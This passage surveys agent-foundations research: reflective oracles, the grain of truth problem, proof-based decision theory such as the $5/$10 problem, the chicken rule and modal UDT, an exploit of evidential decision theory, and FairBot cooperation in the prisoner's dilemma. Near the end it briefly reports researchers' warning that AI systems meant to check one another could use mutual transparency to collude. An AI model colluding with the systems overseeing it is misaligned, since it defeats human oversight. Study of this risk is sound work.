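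In a second 2015 paper, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor replaced the ordinary programs in both constructions with oracle machines. The predictor is then itself an oracle machine, so it falls within its own range of hypotheses. One version draws hypotheses at random, giving simpler ones more weight, and runs each until it finds one whose output matches the observations so far. It then predicts the next bit of that output. jessicata reports that the resulting predictions account for their own effects on the world, and that reflective AIXI accounts for being part of the environment when it chooses its actions.

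### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about one another and update them by Bayes' rule. They proved that in an endlessly repeated game, such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability to what the others really do. Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find. Suppose each player considers a certain set of strategies. The best reply to those beliefs may lie outside the set. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best reply, which may then need adding too. Avoiding this problem requires a set that already contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies in it.

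In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed solving the problem with the set of all strategies that a program can compute using a given reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy, a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy in the set, and a best reply to that mixture.

Their convergence result covers players who don't know the rules of the game, or even that other players exist. Purely Bayesian players can fail to converge because they may believe that exploring is too dangerous. The theorem therefore uses Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1.

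Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, conclude in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof for ordinary Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly, and they extend the oracles beyond programs that output single bits.

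Earlier theorems had suggested that no such solution was possible, but Wyeth and colleagues explain why those theorems don't rule out theirs. John Nachbar's impossibility theorem assumes that for every randomised strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised strategy gives a reasonable probability. The oracle's set contains a randomised strategy with no such counterpart. At step t, this strategy determines what the t-th program is likely to do and does the opposite, so it disagrees with every deterministic strategy at some point.

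Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, two actions will almost never be exactly equal in value. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and in Matching Pennies they never learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set-up doesn't allow arbitrary changes of this kind. They add that the oracle can create exact ties anyway, since its answers about programs that never halt can be chosen freely, and those programs carry some weight in the players' beliefs. This answers the objection, but it makes the result look less natural, because the players' indifference comes from those arbitrary answers rather than from anything they have learned about each other.

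### What can be approximated

The 2016 paper also proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, though nobody may be able to tell when a guess is close enough. For example, the halting problem is limit-computable because a program can start with the guess that another program will run forever, and change the guess if that program stops.

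Fallenstein had guessed in a comment that a variant of the oracle might be approximable in this sense, but thought it less likely that a version of AIXI based on it would be. The first guess was right, but the second was too pessimistic, because the optimal strategies that use a limit-computable oracle are also limit-computable.

The early oracle, which answered 0 about unreliable programs, could not have been computed in the limit. If a program is edited to return 1 whenever it halts, asking the oracle whether the edited program returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2 reveals whether the original is certain to halt whatever answers the oracle gives. Fallenstein showed in the comments that anything able to determine this is as powerful as a double halting oracle, which solves the halting problem even for programs that already have a halting oracle. Limit computation is not that powerful.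 The change in *Multibit reflective oracles* that simplified Solomonoff induction therefore also removed an obstacle to approximating the oracle.

These agents are still far from practical use. In another comment, Fallenstein argued that the interesting distinction is between problems that a program can answer and then halt, and problems where its answers become right only after some unknown point. Computing a limit-computable oracle's answers is a problem of the second, less tractable kind. Fallenstein hoped to find a finite version modelled on AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only hypotheses below a fixed length and running time. The 2015 game theory paper defends the unbounded agents as a way to separate two difficulties, limited computing power and being part of the world one reasons about. That is a reasonable use for them, but it does not address limited computing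 power.

Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, and tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is strong because different oracles can disagree about programs that don't halt. In fact, any probability distribution over sequences of observations is computable with some reflective oracle.

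### A rival oracle and agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about a single predictor, which averages over all programs that make a limited number of queries to that same oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists. Unlike Fallenstein's, it does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt, so the predictor is closer to Solomonoff's. But all agents must start from the same prior beliefs, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action. The query limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, which reflective oracles allow.

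Meulemans and colleagues use both kinds of oracle to build agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and prove that these agents satisfy the grain of truth condition. Fallenstein's agents reason causally, whereas these treat their own choices as evidence about what other agents will do. This lets them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of themselves, where a causal agent would defect because defecting gives it a better result whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, their agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each does as well as possible given its beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to itself.

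Self-AIXI, which other researchers proposed in 2023, looks one step ahead and relies on a prediction of its own later behaviour for the rest. Wyeth and colleagues had used reflective oracles to show that its beliefs about itself can be consistent. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, for some choices of simplicity measure, there is a computable environment in which an agent that looks ahead a fixed number of steps never converges to the best policy, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

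### Learning rules that cover only part of the data

The most recent result concerns prediction alone. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a rule as simple as "every second bit repeats the one before" when the other bits follow no computable pattern. They also showed that a rescaled version, whose probabilities add up to 1, does learn it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that the reflective predictor learns every computable rule of this kind, including rules that give only a range of probabilities for the next bit.

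The proof compares the predictor with a modified copy of itself. The copy follows the rule where it applies and repeats the predictor's forecasts elsewhere. Because programs with the oracle can compute those forecasts, the copy is one of the predictor's hypotheses. No hypothesis can outperform the predictor by more than a fixed total amount, which depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. So the predictor's departures from the rule must shrink towards zero, and the expected sum of their squares has a bound that depends on the length of the rule's description. The same method shows that the predictor is well calibrated on *every* sequence. For example, if it keeps giving forecasts of around 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of those bits will be 1 in the long run.

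Kusum also constructs a predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis it considers. The predictor encodes this information by slightly altering its forecasts for certain histories, chosen so that at most one alteration affects any actual sequence. It is an open question whether the standard reflective predictor's forecasts also contain enough information to do this.

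## Choosing actions by proof

### The $5 and $10 problem

The player in Quirrell's game only had to decide whether a successor was safe. An agent choosing between several actions has to compare what would happen under each, even though it will take only one. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the policy that does best overall, as judged before it makes any observations. It treats this choice as also determining what its copies do and what accurate predictors expect of it.

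Newcomb's problem is the usual test. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it expects you to take the second box alone. A causal agent takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed, while a UDT agent takes only the second because agents with that policy find the million there.

To turn this into a program, one can give the agent the source code of its world and have it search for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I get $10". *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) includes proof search as one of the attempts. A counterpossible is a supposition that is logically impossible. A deterministic program has only one possible output, so supposing that it returns anything else contradicts a mathematical fact.

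Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10 and receives whatever it takes. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Löb's theorem can even supply a proof. Let C be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", and suppose the agent would act on a proof of C before finding any better one. If C is provable, the agent takes the $5, which makes C true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □C → C and, by Löb's theorem, proves C. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

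Such a proof is called spurious, although it is valid. The agent's mistake is to treat it as information about what the $10 is worth.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives a remedy based on an idea of Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov. The agent has an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, and it works as follows:

1. If the proof system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
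2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Nesov had worked it out that April as an instruction to immediately perform any action that implies an absurdity.

Suppose the system proves that taking the $10 yields nothing. It can also prove from the world's source code that taking the $10 yields $10. Both can hold only if the agent does not take the $10, so the system proves that too. But step 1 then makes the agent take the $10, so the system has proved something false. If the system proves only truths, the spurious proof cannot exist. Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make the system inconsistent, but a reader called Misha pointed out that the system would only be unsound, because it would have proved a false statement about the agent without necessarily contradicting itself.

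The same reasoning makes the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem. A commenter suggested giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random instead, so that no action is ruled out. Slepnev replied that the agent's copies would then have to make the same random choices, which is unrealistic when they are separate players.

A simple agent may need this rule, even though it looks like a hack. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen studied agents that search for proofs in a simple order that they know, and showed that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that they behave optimally.

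### Modal UDT

By November 2014, Slepnev had rewritten the idea in provability logic, which treats □ as a logical operator and leaves out the details of arithmetic. In the simplest case of *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the agent has one yes-or-no action A and wants an outcome O to be true. It is defined by

A ↔ □(A → O).

The agent acts exactly when it can prove that acting brings about O. If O is A, then A → O is a tautology, so the agent acts and achieves its goal. If O is "not A", the formula becomes A ↔ □(not A), whose solution is A = □(0 = 1). Since PA does not prove 0 = 1, the agent does not act, and it again achieves its goal.

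With more actions and outcomes, each has its own formula, and provability logic must prove that exactly one action formula and exactly one outcome formula are true. The world may use the agent's action directly, as if it ran the agent's program, but the agent may refer to the world only inside a box, by proving things about it. This restriction prevents an infinite regress, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that every agent has a well-defined action in every such world.

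Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no such action for any outcome, it takes a default action.

In the $5 and $10 case, suppose the agent starts with the outcome "I get $10" and considers taking the $5 first. If PA proved "if I take the $5, I get $10", the agent would take the $5 and get only $5, so PA would have proved a falsehood. There is no such proof, so the agent moves on to "if I take the $10, I get $10", which follows directly from the world's rules. It takes the $10 and never reaches the statement about getting nothing.

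Fallenstein noticed in the comments that this does not eliminate every spurious proof, contrary to Slepnev's claim. If the agent considers the $10 first, PA can prove that the agent takes the $10 and so doesn't take the $5. PA can therefore also prove "if I take the $5, I get $10". This is harmless, since the agent already has the best outcome. Fallenstein's corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Abram Demski pointed out that the search implicitly contains a chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it will not take an action, it can also prove that the action would lead to the best outcome, which gives it a reason to take that action.

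### When modal UDT does as well as possible

In January 2015, Fallenstein used this framework to prove that for every provably fair decision problem, adding some true axiom to PA lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get. A problem is provably fair if provability logic can prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. A problem in which an agent is punished for its source code is not fair in this sense.

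In the proof, a fair problem amounts to a table that assigns one outcome to each action, and the added axiom is that table. The agent can therefore prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. A proof that some action does better cannot lead it to a worse outcome, because the agent would take that action, and the outcome would have to be as good as proved.

An axiom that lists the payoffs seems to give the agent the answer. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff largely avoided this problem by showing that the axiom can be a general statement of consistency, if it is strong enough. The statement says that PA is consistent, that PA with *that* axiom is consistent, and so on for some finite number of steps. It settles every question about a given decision problem that can be expressed in provability logic, though the number of steps needed still depends on the problem.

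The theorem grew out of a two-day visit to MIRI by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who worked with Fallenstein and Soares to prove a version for proofs of limited length. According to Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals*, they compared UDT with other agents in the same situation because this seemed easier than asking what UDT would have got by acting differently. To their surprise, the comparison led to a theorem very quickly.

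### Evil problems and the limits of prediction

No fixed version of modal UDT can do well on every fair problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone had argued informally that every decision theory has an "evil" problem designed to defeat it, and Fallenstein formalized the argument. In the evil problem for a decision theory T, an agent that takes the same action T would take there gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes any other action gets the best. The problem is fair because the reward depends only on the action taken. T does badly, while an agent that blindly takes some other action does well.

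This is compatible with the optimality theorem. For each evil problem, some stronger version of modal UDT succeeds, but that version has an evil problem of its own. One commenter thought that a randomising agent might avoid this difficulty. Fallenstein replied that drnickbone had already covered this case with a problem that offers at least three options and rewards the one T is least likely to choose. The commenter then argued that the winning agent isn't wiser than T, only able to compute for longer. That is a fair reply for anyone who wants to rank decision theories by their principles, although anyone who makes it must accept that no single program does best on every problem.

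Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a different obstacle in problems where the world predicts the agent instead of running it. In one problem, the agent gets a good outcome exactly when PA proves that it takes action a, and in another, exactly when PA proves that it does not take a. An agent can win either one by always making the same choice, but no agent defined by provability formulas wins both.

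If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so all the agent's proof searches would succeed and it would act the same way in both problems. PA can prove this. For the agent to win both problems, PA would have to prove that the agent acts differently in them. PA would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out. The result depends on how strong the predictor is. According to the discussion in *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a predictor with extra consistency axioms can rule out the case where PA is inconsistent, and then one agent can win both problems.

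### The odd counterfactuals of playing chicken

Fallenstein considered another result more troubling than evil problems. Take a choice between two actions:

- Action 2 always gives the middle outcome.
- Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. In that case it gives the worst.

PA proves only truths about the agent, so an agent that takes action 1 always gets the best outcome. Modal UDT takes action 2, because it can prove that action 1 leads to the *worst* outcome. The proof uses Löb's theorem:

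1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome".
2. The agent's search stops at the latest when it finds that action 2 gives the middle outcome. So if the agent takes action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 gives the best or the middle outcome.
3. That proof and the supposed one cannot both be right unless the agent does not take action 1. So PA proves that it does not take action 1.
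4. By the rules of the problem, taking action 1 then gives the worst outcome.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that the statement in step 1 is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the statement.

Fallenstein explains the result in terms of "impossible possible worlds". These are structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms but may contain objects the ordinary numbers do not, including one that counts as a proof of something false. Modal UDT evaluates an action by what happens in all the structures where it takes that action. Here it takes action 1 only in structures where PA "proves" that it won't, which triggers the implicit chicken rule and the penalty.

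The standard in *Third-person counterfactuals* does not reveal the mistake. It says that an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that it does and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. When every action passes this test, modal UDT provably chooses the best of them, and in this problem both actions pass. In other problems, actions visibly fail the test. For example, if action 1 has a good outcome only when PA is consistent, the agent cannot prove what either action leads to, so nobody would expect it to choose well. Fallenstein's proof applies to agents that use PA, and extending it to a stronger agent requires modifying the problem. Replying to a suggestion from LaVictoire, Fallenstein thought it worth trying a version that moves on to stronger systems when PA leaves an outcome undecided.

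Fallenstein had tried a different kind of impossible world in August 2012, in a LessWrong post on UDT with a concrete prior over logical statements. Wei Dai had suggested that uncertainty about mathematics might help with the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein was sceptical, but a paper by the logician Haim Gaifman on reasoning with limited resources suggested a way to define such uncertainty. Roughly, one tosses a fair coin to decide whether each statement is true or false, and starts again if the result contains a contradiction with a short enough proof. A binary digit of π too far along to work out within that limit gets a probability of about one half. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* credits Fallenstein with the formalism and uses it to define a measure of intelligence.

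### Paying to manage the news

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent takes the action that would be the best news. The philosopher David Lewis objected that such an agent manages the news instead of changing the world. In the standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and an agent following EDT seems bound to avoid smoking even though smoking does no harm. Fallenstein found this example unconvincing for an AI, which would know its own goals. It would already know whether it had the desire, so it would learn nothing more from its choice.

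Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014) gives an example devised with Soares. An EDT agent invests in shares and believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher can predict what the agent will do and knows whether there is a scandal. The researcher emails the agent to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The email explains all this.

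Once the agent has the email, paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. But paying is the worse policy. An agent that always refuses loses $150 million in 0.4 per cent of cases, or $600,000 on average. An agent that always pays loses the same amount to scandals and also pays $100 million in the other 99.6 per cent of cases, for an average loss of about $100.2 million.

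Demski replied that an EDT agent warned in advance would send the researcher's emails straight to spam. Fallenstein agreed, and took this as a sign that EDT is unstable when an agent can modify itself. Causal agents have a similar weakness. A causal agent facing Newcomb's problem would pay for a potion that made it unable to lift more than one box, provided the predictor had not yet examined the agent. An EDT agent can avoid the loss by planning ahead, but it does so by making sure that it never has to apply EDT to the email.

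The *termite dilemma*, also known as XOR blackmail, is a better-known puzzle with the same structure. A landlord gets a letter saying that either they will pay $1,000 or their building has termites that will cost $1,000,000, but not both. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) likewise argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example, because several rival theories give the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem, so it cannot show what is wrong with EDT.

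### Deciding whether to exist

*Exploiting EDT* is a variation on a LessWrong post by Fallenstein about "the sin of updating when you can change whether you exist". The post is part of an early 2014 series on updateless anthropics, or how to reason from the fact that one exists. Fallenstein calls a conscious observer in a program that nobody runs an l-zombie, or logical zombie. In some problems, an agent's decision affects whether the version of it making that decision is conscious or an l-zombie. An agent that takes its own existence as given ignores this effect of its policy, much as the EDT agent takes the email as given. Fallenstein's toy theory, SUDT, applies the updateless approach to such cases.

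Readers disagreed about whether a decision procedure has an output if nobody runs it. One argued that it does, just as π has a googolth digit whether or not anyone calculates it. Another answered that it has no output, only one that it *would* have. That is enough for the decision theory, since a predictor acts on what the agent would do. The theory does not depend on whether an l-zombie has any kind of existence.

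### FairBot and its descendants

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Programs that can read each other's source code can achieve mutual cooperation if each cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but even a trivial difference in formatting breaks this method. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Fallenstein wrote with Barasz, Christiano, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky, presents a less fragile one.

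Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other without any prior trust, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also stops an agent from trusting its successor. Let C be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If C is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true. PA can prove this implication, □C → C, from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves C, and both programs cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that what PA proves about the programs is true.

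The original FairBot may search for a proof forever. Andrew Critch later proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it for a FairBot that only searches proofs up to length k. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) lists finding how large k must be in a specific proof system as an open problem. Levine also asks mathematicians to establish a technical condition that Critch's argument needs. Until they do, the result doesn't give a practical limit for the search.

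*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks results of this kind in the proof assistant Lean 4. It also settles an open question about what happens when DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about proof lengths, the Lean theorem states that dependence.

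They then gave each program only partial information about its opponent. In their experiments, cooperation increased as the programs could learn more about each other. They see this partly as a warning, because AI systems meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

This line of work comes from the six-author paper and Critch's extension of it. Fallenstein's posts on modal UDT use the same logic for a different purpose, though Fallenstein noted in a comment on Slepnev's post that modal UDT can be treated as the same general kind of program as FairBot. The optimality theorem does not apply to games between such programs. It covers only problems in which the world runs the agent and rewards it for what it does, while FairBot's reward depends on what its opponent can prove about it.
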